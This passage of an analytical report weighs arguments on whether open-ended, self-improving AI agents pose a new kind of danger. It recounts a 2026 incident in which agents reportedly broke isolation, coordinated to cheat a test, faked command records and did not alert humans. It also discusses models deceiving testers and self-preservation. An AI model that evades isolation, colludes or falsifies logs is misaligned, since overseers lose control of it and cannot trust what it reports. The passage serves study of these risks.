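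In a later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace the danger to "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. They see two sources for it. The first is that models learn to imitate people and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. The second is that developers then reward models for the effects of their answers, such as a user's approval, which favours steering people over answering honestly.

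The proposed remedy is an AI system that predicts without acting. It could forecast what a fraudster would do next without wanting the money. It would be trained to explain a fixed body of data and would never be rewarded for the effects of its answers on the world. The data would also separate facts from claims, so the system would not treat a written statement that a bridge is safe as the same kind of evidence as a measurement of the bridge.

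Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To be dangerous, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible predictors do that, and nothing in the training would favour them. The proof does not cover errors caused by missing data, misuse, or what happens when someone builds the predictor into an agent. The 2025 paper explains that a user could easily build such an agent by repeatedly asking the predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers, and feeding back the results. In this report's terms, the user would have written a scaffold.

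LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio and several of his co-authors work, designs on the principle that understanding, however deep, can be separated from preferences about how the world should go. Soares, however, believes that research beyond the limits of existing knowledge requires purposeful habits that bring danger. If Bengio is right, a system could help people accumulate knowledge indefinitely without any aims of its own, and the danger would lie in agency alone. The proposed predictor can't yet settle this, because the 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that separates facts from claims but does not provide a finished method for it.

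They agree that greater capability makes current agents more dangerous. In a talk at a machine learning conference, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio said that researchers had observed more deception and self-preservation as models became better at reasoning and planning. But researchers have also been setting up experiments to draw out such behaviour, so a growing number of cases does not by itself show that it is becoming more common in ordinary use.

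### Compared with ordinary failures

The table compares the reservoir example with two simpler failures: the coin game and the "sugar cube" answer to a riddle about a coffee bean.

| | A wrong answer | A wrongly learned goal | The failure this argument predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | The riddle | The coin game | The reservoir |
| **Where the novelty comes from** | A user asks an unusual question | People change the setting | The system's own discoveries and constructions change the setting |
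| **Does the fault end with the run?** | Yes, unless someone saves the answer or acts on it | No, because the goal is in the weights | No, because the goal is in the weights, and the system's tools, notes and access also remain |
| **Does more capability help?** | Usually | Only with reaching the goal, whichever goal it is | No, because the system finds more harmful options and carries them out better |
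| **What repair requires** | Correcting the answer | Retraining with the coin in many different places | Correcting the goal for situations that nobody has listed, and finding and undoing what the system has built |

The last column differs because the system itself brings about the situation in which its wrong goal does harm. A wrong goal alone doesn't explain the difference, since the agent in the coin game has one too. Developers know the game has a coin, so they can vary its position. The river laboratory had no such reason to include reservoir schedules in the agent's training.

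Some of the last column applies to less advanced systems too. Any agent with external memory can leave a bad note behind, even if it can't keep learning indefinitely. More capability makes things worse only if the agent's goal is at least slightly wrong. An agent whose goal was to protect the people downstream could use its access to the reservoir to warn the operator about a flood.

### Was Ev careless?

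An obvious objection to Byrnes's story is that Ev should have foreseen much of this. She gave people a taste for sugar and the intelligence to refine it, so she could have expected sweets. Early forms of contraception and mind-altering drugs already existed in her test environment. On this view, AI developers could foresee more than she did by thinking harder.

Byrnes hopes they will, but expects some of them to be careless. He complains that the AI researcher Yann LeCun keeps proposing drives for AI that, in Byrnes's view, would obviously lead to a callous pursuit of power. He also points out that surprises look predictable in hindsight, as ice cream does to someone who has eaten it. A system that can invent technology and try to change society will have options that its developers have never thought of, so they can't review each one in advance.

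One reader of the essay objected that Ev gave people only a few crude drives, while developers give models millions of personal stories, court decisions and works of philosophy, and written rules for how to behave. This is a real weakness in the analogy, because it suggests that developers can convey what they want far more precisely than Ev could. Quintin Pope and Beren Millidge have made a more general case for optimism on similar grounds. Byrnes answers that a system may know exactly what people want, but it's an open question whether it will stay motivated to act on this as its ideas and options repeatedly change. He thinks models without the full loop can't provide evidence on that, however well they behave.

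Developers could also try to make the intended aim an explicit goal inside the system, which Ev couldn't do. Byrnes leans towards pessimism about this. If nobody can correct the system later, the goal has to last through unlimited rounds of the loop, and he knows of no precedent that would show whether it could.

### Testing and supervision

Developers also have tools that Ev did not use. They can test a system in an isolated environment before release, examine its internal workings, and watch it while it runs. Byrnes favours testing but doubts it can give much confidence. He has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can observe his own mind directly, yet says he has no idea what humanity will be like in the distant future. An AI system that ran a company would have to keep working out new things in new fields, which no test could cover beforehand. Yudkowsky adds that a capable system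 might behave well during tests to deceive the people running them.

Byrnes takes supervision more seriously, and says it "really changes the mental image". Ev went away for 100,000 years, whereas people can check on an AI system every day. The danger then depends on how much the system can change between checks. Someone who reviewed the river agent's new connections after every run would find its access to the reservoir before the agent had used it much, while someone who looked only at the monthly error figures would see a steady improvement.

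This reply works as long as people can keep up with the system and understand what they see. Yudkowsky doubts that they can, because a system useful for finding things people don't know will make plans that people can't fully evaluate. Byrnes accepts that people currently take part in almost every round of the loop, judging a model's ideas and choosing which to keep. But he expects developers to build systems that don't need this help, and thinks safety plans that assume people will always provide it extrapolate too far from the present.

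### When, and how suddenly

None of the five steps has a date. In January 2025, Byrnes found that public models lacked the full loop, and he expected a future advance to supply it. He guessed that the transition would be more gradual than a single training run and might take a couple of years. Yudkowsky thinks fast gains in capability are likely. Karnofsky expects progress to be explosively fast by any normal standard, though not quite as close to overnight as he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares imagine.

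The argument holds whichever view of the speed of change is right, but people would have less chance to respond to a faster change. If it took two years, they could see and repair some early failures, but if it took a weekend, they would have to rely on whatever safeguards were already in place.

News about AI research doesn't settle the timing either. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning it could complete most of a given task from a general instruction, under human supervision. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Fortune that people had been using each generation of models to help build the next for years.

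Byrnes and Soares both say they are not talking about recursive self-improvement. In Byrnes's analogy, AI that builds better AI corresponds to early humans breeding more intelligent descendants. Humans got from stone tools to nuclear weapons without doing that. An agent could therefore start accumulating knowledge in an open-ended way at a company where people still design every model.

It is also hard to say what would count against the argument. Soares wrote in 2022 that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, because he expected models to give them before the sharp left turn. He said he might change his mind if systems passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, but he did not specify the levels. He also conceded that most of the advance warning he expected had already appeared, so people who were sceptical then would probably stay sceptical until it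 was too late.

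## The case that it is a familiar danger in larger form

Sceptics make two objections to this argument, and someone could accept either without the other. Some say it rests on a mistaken view of learning, with the wrong explanation of why humans became so capable and too low an estimate of how well an AI system can absorb human values. Others attribute what AI agents did in 2026 to weak security and badly set tasks, and see no need for a new category of risk.

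### Why humans took off

Humans became vastly more capable while their brains stayed much the same. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that this leap came from overcoming a limit specific to evolution. An animal learns a great deal during its life, but nearly all of it is lost when the animal dies, because genes pass on very little of it. Once people could teach each other, they stopped losing most of what they learned. Pope thinks AI has no similar gain to make, because training changes the weights directly and the training text already contains much of what people have worked out.

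Easing one bottleneck, the loss of knowledge between generations, can greatly increase how much knowledge accumulates, even if nobody gets better at learning. Suppose each generation learns an amount L, adds it to what it inherits, and passes on a fraction r of the total. The inherited stock settles at rL/(1 − r), which is about 0.01L when r is 1%, 9L when r is 90% and 99L when r is 99%. If nothing is lost, the stock grows by L every generation.

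In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes replies that Pope covers only the first step of the three-step loop. Language models may pass ideas on as readily as humans do, but nonsense spreads without selection. Byrnes's example is misleading AI-generated images filling up search results. If AI systems still lack the other two steps, acquiring them could bring a large gain.

Agents also have a reserve of the kind Pope describes. For an agent without external memory, r is zero, and a memory that worked well would remove that bottleneck. The gain would depend on how much the agent learns in a run, which may be little compared with what its model learned in training. On PAST-Bench, turning on the memory often didn't help. Byrnes is right that a reserve may exist, but nobody has shown that it is large. His reply also doesn't support the idea of a sudden jump, and he doesn't expect one himself.

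A reader of Byrnes's essay gave another reason to expect gradual change. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the computing power needed for a model's main training rises as the 20th power of the desired accuracy, so doubling the accuracy would take about a million times as much. If each model is only slightly better than the last, safety methods that worked on one will probably work on the next. Byrnes answers that people invented science without growing bigger brains, and his argument is the stronger one. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on SWE-bench using the same underlying model, so slow growth in models doesn't guarantee slow growth in what agents can do with them.

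### Judging and producing

Pope also argues that a system can teach itself a subject only if it is better at judging its own work than at producing it. It can then make many attempts, score them and train on the best. Otherwise, training on its own work reinforces its mistakes. On this view, AI would improve quickly in chess and programming, where checking is easy, and stop improving in fields where checking is hard. Pope sees few ways for progress to be very fast, but one is for a system to gather its own evidence, for example by collecting and analysing biological data much faster than human scientists do.

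Salvaggio points to similar limits. Recent gains in code and mathematics owe much to training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and he doubts that skill at these carries over to everything else self-improvement would require. He compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Agents that share the same training supply little variety, however many a company runs. He cites a 2026 study in which models were given the questions behind unpublished conference papers and the human researchers graded the results. The models could build the software for the experiments, but they didn't take feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. Anthropic's agents did much better on weak supervision, where they had a numerical score to improve.

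Byrnes accepts that the gap matters, but thinks Pope underrates discernment, which can itself improve. He calls measuring an AI system's progress by counting its datasets and training runs "complete nonsense". One commenter offered religion as a counterexample. Religious ideas change constantly, but the best predictor of people's religion is the one they were born into, so discernment seems to have little influence on which religion they hold.

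The history of mathematics shows that Pope's condition is not a fixed limit, but it doesn't show that an AI system's judgement will improve by itself in law or military strategy. Pope's argument explains well why self-improvement has gone furthest where checks are reliable, but a system with better judgement could meet his condition in other fields too.

### Knowing what people want

Beren Millidge's *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024) argues that it is usually easier to know what one wants to happen than to bring it about. Almost everyone opposes making a super-plague, for example, though hardly anyone knows how to make one. People can therefore give an AI system preferences about things that nobody can do yet. The system could then act as people would like in situations well beyond its present abilities, and it could ask or act cautiously when unsure. If so,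 alignment generalizes further than capabilities, the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

Byrnes replies that a system that knows what people want may not stay motivated by it. A system working on a protein problem may find inventive ways to solve it, which is what its users want. It may also find inventive ways to satisfy any other goals its training gave it, just as someone who used to climb hills for the view may now get the same pleasure from a video game.

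In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, AI agents seem to have known that they were doing something wrong. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes an OpenAI agent's written reasoning: "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." The hacking went ahead anyway. According to Platformer, METR searched the records and found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

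This is suggestive, but it is a poor test of Millidge's argument. Newport warns that a model's written reasoning may have little to do with what produced its behaviour. The argument also concerns systems that have been taught human preferences, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suspects that OpenAI gave some of the models no alignment training. The blogger Scott Alexander reprinted Shlegeris's comment in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026).

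Two of Byrnes's readers supported Millidge's side. One noted that human drives respond to crude signals such as sweetness, while an AI system's goals could refer to concepts, which carry over better to new situations. The other pointed out that people still avoid injury in a world full of cars, so a strong drive can persist through great change. Training would presumably reinforce "don't kill humans" very strongly.

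Byrnes also worries about AI systems that do follow human preferences. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses that could escape from a laboratory, and an obedient system would help with it. A system that talked officials out of the research would be acting on its own judgement, and nobody could justify that judgement by the preferences that led to the research. This is a good objection to relying on obedience alone, but it doesn't show that obedience breaks down in new situations. Byrnes shows that Millidge's argument about new situations is incomplete, because a system that knows what people want may not be motivated to do it, but he doesn't show that motivation will usually fail.

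### How evolution turned out

Yudkowsky and Soares treat natural selection as a precedent for failure. Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), and Katja Grace, in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), think natural selection did rather well. In most countries, women average fewer than the roughly 2.1 children needed to keep the population steady. But the species survives, and if people's descendants settle the universe, that would be a natural extension of what evolution selected for.

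Byrnes says he claims only that the human case was surprising. This defends his own argument but not Soares's, which depends on it being a failure. If the only known precedent is arguably a success, it can't show that alignment fails once competence spreads. Developers may still want to avoid surprises that large, especially if they couldn't reverse them.

Pope can't easily use this argument alongside his own, because if evolution is too unlike AI training to be evidence of danger, it can't be evidence of safety either.

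Byrnes sees a pattern in surprises such as ice cream, social media and virtual friends, which all satisfy old drives more directly than anything before them. A reader replied that societies notice this and correct it, as they did with nicotine. That correction took decades, so the example is reassuring only if AI systems change slowly enough for people to notice and correct problems.

### Faulty systems and badly set tasks

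Other sceptics start from the Hugging Face incident, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way around their isolation from each other and about 700 joined an attack to cheat on a test. Vivek Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, blames basic faults in the scaffold and the systems around it, and would examine these closely before turning to alignment for an explanation. The agents could falsify the record of their own actions, although elementary security practice is to keep such records where the system being recorded cannot alter them. The scaffold was deliberately permissive, which makes sense for researchers who want to see a model's raw abilities. Haldar also asks about ordinary monitoring of network traffic into and out of the test environment, which any senior operations engineer should demand.

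The test had faults too. ExploitGym gives an agent a known flaw in some software and scores it on whether it can use that flaw to break in and retrieve a hidden string. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reprints an analysis by David Spies, who found that the tasks often had unintended solutions. The designers left these in place and had a language model decide afterwards whether the agent had used the intended one. An agent that saw two ways in might therefore have to guess which would count. In Alexander's example, it could guess and accept a 50% risk of failure, or try to get the answer key. He worries more that training tasks have similar flaws, which would teach models that honest work fails and hacking succeeds.

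Cooperation between agents is harder to explain this way. Newport first described a "swarm" as one agent handing parts of a job to others so that no single prompt becomes too long. He corrected this on 1 September 2026, because METR's report implied that OpenAI had run many hundreds of agents independently. A commenter on his essay quoted OpenAI's statement that it had trained the main model "to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration", and argued that the model's collaboration was therefore unsurprising. Another replied that handing work to a subordinate is different from hundreds of agents, each with its own task, organising themselves without a manager. Training for collaboration makes such organisation more likely, but a developer can't tell from that training what the agents will organise themselves to do.

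Melanie Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, summed up the engineering view to Scientific American: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks."

Newport points out that most AI systems are predictable and controllable, including some that outperform people. He blames one design, the agent loop, when companies give it powerful tools and no supervision. He wants regulators to strongly constrain this design and hold companies strictly liable for the damage it causes. So Newport rejects talk of AI going rogue but still wants some systems treated separately, mostly the same ones that worry Byrnes.

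### "Rogue" and "civilization"

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the incident as the rise and fall of three agent "civilizations", and critics objected to his language as much as to the story. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. The neuroscientist Anil Seth said agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope", according to Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026). Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* reports his concern that such language could distract people from lax isolation and testing, and could lead them to think that agents are conscious and deserve legal rights. The economist Christian Catalini added that the race among AI companies gives them a strong incentive to neglect security.

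Patel replied that the behaviour can't be understood without words like "intention" and "collaboration". Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped Patel with the essay, told Axios that the agents aren't human but that the incident is extremely hard to describe in other terms. Even Moody found it hard to think of other words that would suit agents that risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

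In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke argues that we can predict agents better by treating them as human-like. For example, one of Newport's commenters said that if the agents acted as they did because they "believed" the scorer would look at how they got their answers, they should have skipped many of those actions when they didn't believe this. Researchers could test this by telling one group of agents that the scorer sees only the answers.

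Seth may well be right that the agents have no experiences, but this has little bearing on how dangerous they are. A chess program has no feelings either, yet its opponent can still predict its moves better by assuming that it is trying to capture the queen. The comparison with water is too general, because every program follows its code, whether it is safe or dangerous, and the scaffold's code is a simple loop that contains no plan for hacking anyone. The objection is much stronger as a point about responsibility. Calling an agent "rogue" suggests that it escaped from careful owners, but a company built it, set its task and left it unwatched.

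Salvaggio's question about what counts as the "self" in self-improvement also applies here. He says that where people draw a system's boundaries affects their understanding of what it can do. Someone who looks at one agent sees a program cheating on a test. Someone who looks at the group of agents and its message board sees a system that made progress on cheating by pooling results. Someone who also includes the company sees an organisation with poor controls. These descriptions are compatible, so the last one doesn't refute the others.

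### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the most thorough version of the sceptical view. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, classes AI with electricity and the internet and objects to treating it as something like a separate species. A normal technology can still have large effects, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares the scale of AI's effects to that of the Industrial Revolution.

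In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between security specialists and AI safety researchers. They agree with the specialists that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they don't think decades-old security methods will be enough for more capable agents. They want more investment in control, which means limiting what agents can do, and expect it to achieve more than the same investment in alignment. They also reject the assumption that any rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and argue for identifying specific risks, such as hacking, biological weapons and military AI, and building defences against each.

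They also admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They say they also underplayed how unevenly AI abilities develop, and so underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking.

Kapoor and Narayanan think their "continuity hypothesis" has held up, because the agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks, so society had a chance to react. Alexander warns against taking comfort from a mild first case, because the first cloud of a hurricane brings only light rain. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the danger is small, but Kapoor and Narayanan conclude only that there will be warnings. A bigger problem for them is that investigators are more likely to find the agents that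 hide badly. Moody quotes Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's report, as saying that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands. These seemed to be small and fairly obvious tests, but she found it hard to rule out more extensive fakes that were harder to detect.

### From ordinary steps to an ordinary whole

The engineering critics could be right about every step without the whole process being ordinary. They say that the agents shared a server, the scaffold was permissive, the test could penalise honest work, and OpenAI had trained the model to persist and collaborate.

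Steps with the same ordinary cause can add up to very different outcomes, as they do in nuclear fission. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes 0.9 further splits on average, one split leads to an average of ten in total, counting the first. At 0.99 the total is a hundred, and above one the reaction can keep growing. Each split has the same cause on both sides of that threshold, but people who handle uranium take great care not to cross it by accident. Open-ended learning might have a similar threshold, at which each discovery leads on average to at least one more. The Hugging Face incident doesn't show that the agents were near such a threshold, but identifying the cause of each step can't rule it out.

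"Weak isolation" is also true of every escape, since an agent can get out only if its isolation was too weak to hold it, so it can't show whether the danger is a familiar one. Comparing the agent with other software is more informative. An ordinary web server connected to the same shared storage would not have searched for a way out or left messages about what it found. Although the fault in the storage was familiar, exploiting it in this way took an unusual kind of program.

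However, a new category is useful only if it changes what people should do. If standard precautions keep working as agents become more capable, the engineering critics will have been right about what matters. The category becomes useful if agents keep finding ways out that nobody thought to close. In other incidents in 2026, agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board, and one agent invented human identities to get malicious code into a public project. Engineers can fix each of these weaknesses, but fixing a package server would not have protected the wiki.

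### What would count as a difference in kind

Narayanan is the most explicit about when the normal-technology framework would stop applying. He says it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement (RSI). In a September 2026 note, he argues that even if AI could do every well-specified task in a job, people would still do the work between tasks, which would help them stay in control. He thinks they could lose control under "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI builds its own successors.

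Byrnes's threshold is different because it doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. Byrnes would worry about agents that accumulated knowledge for months without human help, but Narayanan might not count them as the discontinuity he has in mind.

The continuity hypothesis would be weakened if agents caused serious harm without milder cases beforehand, or if investigators found that agents had long been hiding such behaviour. Haldar's explanation would fail if the same thing happened in a system with tamper-proof logs, close network monitoring and a restrictive scaffold. To answer Shlegeris, the model would also need to have had full alignment training.

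Pope's argument would be weakened by a system that gathers its own data in a very fast cycle, or one that keeps improving in fields where nobody can reliably check its results. Millidge's would be weakened by a system that had learned what people want and reliably acted on it, then stopped doing so as its own discoveries gave it new options. The coin game described earlier isn't such a case, because its agent had never learned to pursue the coin.

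## The case for building such systems with safeguards

Some researchers accept that AI systems that learn from their own discoveries carry unusual risks, but want to build them anyway. They argue that AI's greatest benefits, such as new medicines and new science, will come from systems that can go beyond what people already know. Several of them have worked on such systems for years, and in 2026 some raised very large sums to continue.

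### Why a fixed system might not be enough

David Silver led research at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to reach a goal by trial and error, and Richard Sutton co-wrote a well-known textbook on it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that training on human writing is approaching its limit. AI companies have used, or will soon use, most of the text that could still improve a strong model, and no text contains proofs that nobody has found yet. An agent therefore has to produce its own data by acting and seeing what happens. For example, AlphaProof, a program for proving theorems, started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

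Human judgement also limits what an agent can learn. If experts score its proposals before anyone tries them, the agent can't learn a strategy that the experts underrate. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. For example, a cake recipe would be scored by people who ate the cake, not by an expert who read the recipe and guessed how it would turn out.

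Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, start from a definition. They call a system open-ended, for a given observer, if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the system's T-th product after studying the first t, and let E be the average over chance. The two conditions are:

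Novel: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnable: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T

A system is novel if its products keep getting harder to predict for someone who has stopped studying it, and learnable if someone who keeps studying it gets better at predicting any particular product. A television showing random static is not novel, because a viewer who has learned the statistics of static has nothing left to learn. If it keeps switching to unrelated kinds of noise, it is not learnable, because watching past channels doesn't help the viewer predict the next one. AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself, meets both conditions, because human players improved by studying it and it kept finding ways to beat them.

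A model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended, because an observer who can model the data eventually stops being surprised. A large enough dataset might in principle teach a model how to make discoveries. But people seldom record how they got from one idea to the next, so Hughes and colleagues think it will be faster to have the system form and test its own hypotheses.

This is a good argument that something has to keep acting on the world and learning from the results, but that doesn't have to be the AI. Scientists could run experiments that a fixed model suggests, then train the next model on what they find. Bengio's proposed predictor could work this way. This would be slower, so the case for autonomous systems depends on how much faster they would be and how much that is worth.

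### AI that designs AI

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, wants to automate AI research. In his programme of "AI-generating algorithms", a search process would invent new kinds of network and new ways of learning. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe its most ambitious form as a search that takes over the work of the whole AI research community. They want the search to explore widely because nobody can tell early on which ideas will matter. AI researchers could not see the potential of deep networks for many years, and a search that kept only the best performers at the time might have dropped them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune helped develop, keeps low-scoring agents in its archive for a similar reason.

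Clune has since co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence with Tim Rocktäschel, one of Hughes's co-authors, and others. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company plans to build AI that improves AI and then extend the approach to other sciences. Amazon supplies its computing. In an Amazon press release in July 2026, Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, said that Recursive's advantage "will compound" as its research loops run autonomously.

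Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which wants to build a "superlearner" that endlessly discovers knowledge and skills without human data, according to Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026). Fortune (2026) calls the company's $1.1 billion seed round the largest ever in Europe. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, is also backing the company.

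Clune works on self-improving AI despite having lost sleep over its dangers. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he argues that superintelligent AI could cure all diseases and create great abundance, and that these benefits probably outweigh the risks. He also thinks people will inevitably build self-improving AI, so those who care about safety should help.

Inevitability is the weaker of these reasons. Even if someone is bound to build such a system, the timing can change, and so can how much people know by then about controlling it. A company with $650 million may cause it to be built sooner. Clune's reasoning holds if careful developers get there first and others adopt their precautions, or if the careful ones make discoveries about safety that they could not make otherwise. He and Bengio, with others, co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Science* on managing extreme risks from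 AI, so people who agree that the danger is serious can still disagree about whether to build such systems.

Clune puts the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five, according to *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026). Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on the subject at Stanford, told Schlak that people still choose which code the AI should improve and have to check the result. Like Pope, he sees checking as the main obstacle.

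### Creativity and control

Members of this group acknowledge that open-ended search is harder to direct than ordinary training, in which developers define what they want and reward it. In an open-ended search, developers set up conditions from which something useful might emerge, which makes them more like economic regulators than product designers. They describe this as the main difficulty.

Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the search may reward something other than what the designers want, and that the agents it produces may pursue something different from both. Like Soares, they use evolution as an example. Hunger once kept people alive, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

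Soares treats this gap as a warning. Ecoffet and colleagues also see something good in it, because people used their reason to question their drives and pursue justice, love and knowledge. A society devoted entirely to reproduction would discard most of that as inefficient. They conclude that it may even be desirable for an AI system to outgrow the incentives that produced it. But humans see their own case as a success because they judge it by the values that came out of it. Ev, the designer in Byrnes's story, might disagree. Ecoffet and colleagues also accept, as Soares does, that a highly capable system could pursue a worthless goal.

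The paper illustrates the trade-off by comparing two societies trying to develop a technology. One lets its scientists study anything and publish everything, while in the other a central agency decides what they work on and what they may share. The free society will probably discover more, including better weapons. The paper does not specify where the best balance lies.

Its examples from biology are mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can shape what an open-ended process has already produced. But cane toads released in Australia to solve a problem devastated local ecosystems and left the problem unsolved. The breeders chose which foxes reproduced in every generation, while nobody could control which toads reproduced after their release. If AI is similar, keeping control of selection matters more than getting the starting conditions right.

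The definition from Hughes and colleagues makes this difficulty more precise. A safety test is a prediction made at some fixed time t, and a system that is novel in their sense will always later produce something that is harder to predict from that time. This supports the first step of the argument that such systems pose a different kind of danger, and Hughes and colleagues want to build them.

A system can be surprising in one respect and predictable in another. AlphaGo's moves astonished experts, but it could only place stones on a board. An agent that can write code and use the internet is much harder to predict, because its discoveries can also change what it can do. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) warns that guidance that works for such a system at one stage may stop working later, so people would have to keep revising it.

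### The proposed safeguards

Silver and Sutton propose a reward that people can adjust. A user might ask an agent to improve their fitness, and a neural network would turn the request into a score based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would then report how satisfied they were, and the system would revise the score. A little human feedback could therefore direct a lot of autonomous learning. If an agent were making far too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

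The proposal addresses the claim that reality doesn't correct bad aims, because people would correct them. In the river example, farmers would complain about the water shortage, and the laboratory would add their needs to the agent's score. But the complaints would come in August, after the agent had changed the releases, and someone would have to trace the shortage to a forecasting program.

An agent can raise a user's satisfaction score by helping, by flattering the user or by hiding bad news. Byrnes has argued that the "Era of Experience" leaves its alignment problem unsolved. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he makes the related point that powerful AI will be able to persuade people of false things as well as true ones. The adjustable reward should work well while people can see and judge what an agent has done. It is least reliable when the agent knows much more than they do, which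 is the situation these researchers hope to create.

Silver and Sutton also expect the physical world to slow these systems down, since even a drug designed by AI needs trials that take time. That is reasonable for medicine, but such delays give little protection in mathematics or programming. AlphaProof generated about a thousand proofs for every one it started with, and Recursive plans to begin with AI research, where many experiments need only computers. Silver and Sutton concede that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that stop reasoning in human terms may be harder to understand.

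Hughes and colleagues argue that people must be able to understand what an open-ended system produces. If they can no longer learn from its output, it is no longer open-ended for them and they can't supervise it. Hughes and colleagues favour systems designed to teach their users and to point out results that are unexpected and possibly important. But they say directing such a system towards a goal while keeping it open-ended is an unsolved problem. They also want safety measures that grow stronger with each failure, which can only work if the early failures are small enough to recover from.

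Other proposals are experiments. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running an open-ended search for a while, copying it, and letting the copies continue with different random choices. If the copies end up very different, testing one reveals little about the others. Another experiment would have a search look for as many new behaviours as possible for a simulated robot without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. This is hard because the search has to predict whether a behaviour will cause a crash before testing it.

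Clune would also use open-ended search to look for faults in AI models. He cites Rainbow Teaming, an existing method that generates many different prompts designed to make a model misbehave, so that developers can correct the weaknesses it finds. Such methods can find problems that human testers would miss. But they only test a model as it is at the time, and an agent that keeps learning may have changed a month later.

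### Trusting the process

Even if nobody can predict where open-ended learning will lead, developers could give AI systems humanlike social and moral drives and accept the outcome, as people do with each new generation of children. Byrnes calls this a "cop-out option". It would mean defining "good" as whatever those systems came to want after learning and reflection.

The comparison holds only if an AI system has such drives and doesn't just describe them well. People trust the next generation partly because children are born with much the same capacity for affection, guilt and sympathy as their parents. They also trust it because thousands of earlier generations turned out recognisably human, but nobody has comparable experience with AI.

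The drives would also have to persist as the system learns. Byrnes worries that even human social drives may stop working as they should once people can satisfy them with charming virtual friends, and he thinks AI systems with humanlike social instincts could fail in the same way. Ecoffet and colleagues raise the more hopeful possibility that, if there are objective moral truths, capable agents could reason their way to the same ones as people. But philosophers disagree about whether such truths exist, and an agent might know them without caring about them.

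Children also take decades to gain power, while older people are still around to teach them, argue with them and stop them. They disagree with each other, so one person's bad values usually meet resistance. A thousand copies of one model would share its faults and might gain influence within months. The comparison therefore works best for AI systems that differ from one another, gain power slowly and remain subject to checks by others. Even then it is imperfect, because people must eventually leave the world to their children but can choose not to hand it to AI.

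### Where the three views disagree about facts

Some of the disagreement is about how much risk the benefits justify, which no experiment can settle. Much of the rest comes down to five questions of fact:

- Do agents build lasting knowledge and infrastructure when nobody asks them to? If Soares is right, they should do so whenever it helps them reach a goal. Haldar and Newport put more weight on permissive scaffolds and a lack of supervision.
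- Does accumulated experience change how agents behave? Silver and Sutton hope it will make agents more responsive to people, while Soares expects it to wear away their restraint. Millidge's argument suggests that preferences learned from people will carry over to new situations.
- Do tests made beforehand predict later behaviour? Byrnes doubts that they can give much confidence. Clune expects automated testing to find many faults in time to correct them.
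- How fast does self-improvement compound? Socher expects each gain to help produce the next, while Pope expects progress to stall wherever a system can't judge its own work.
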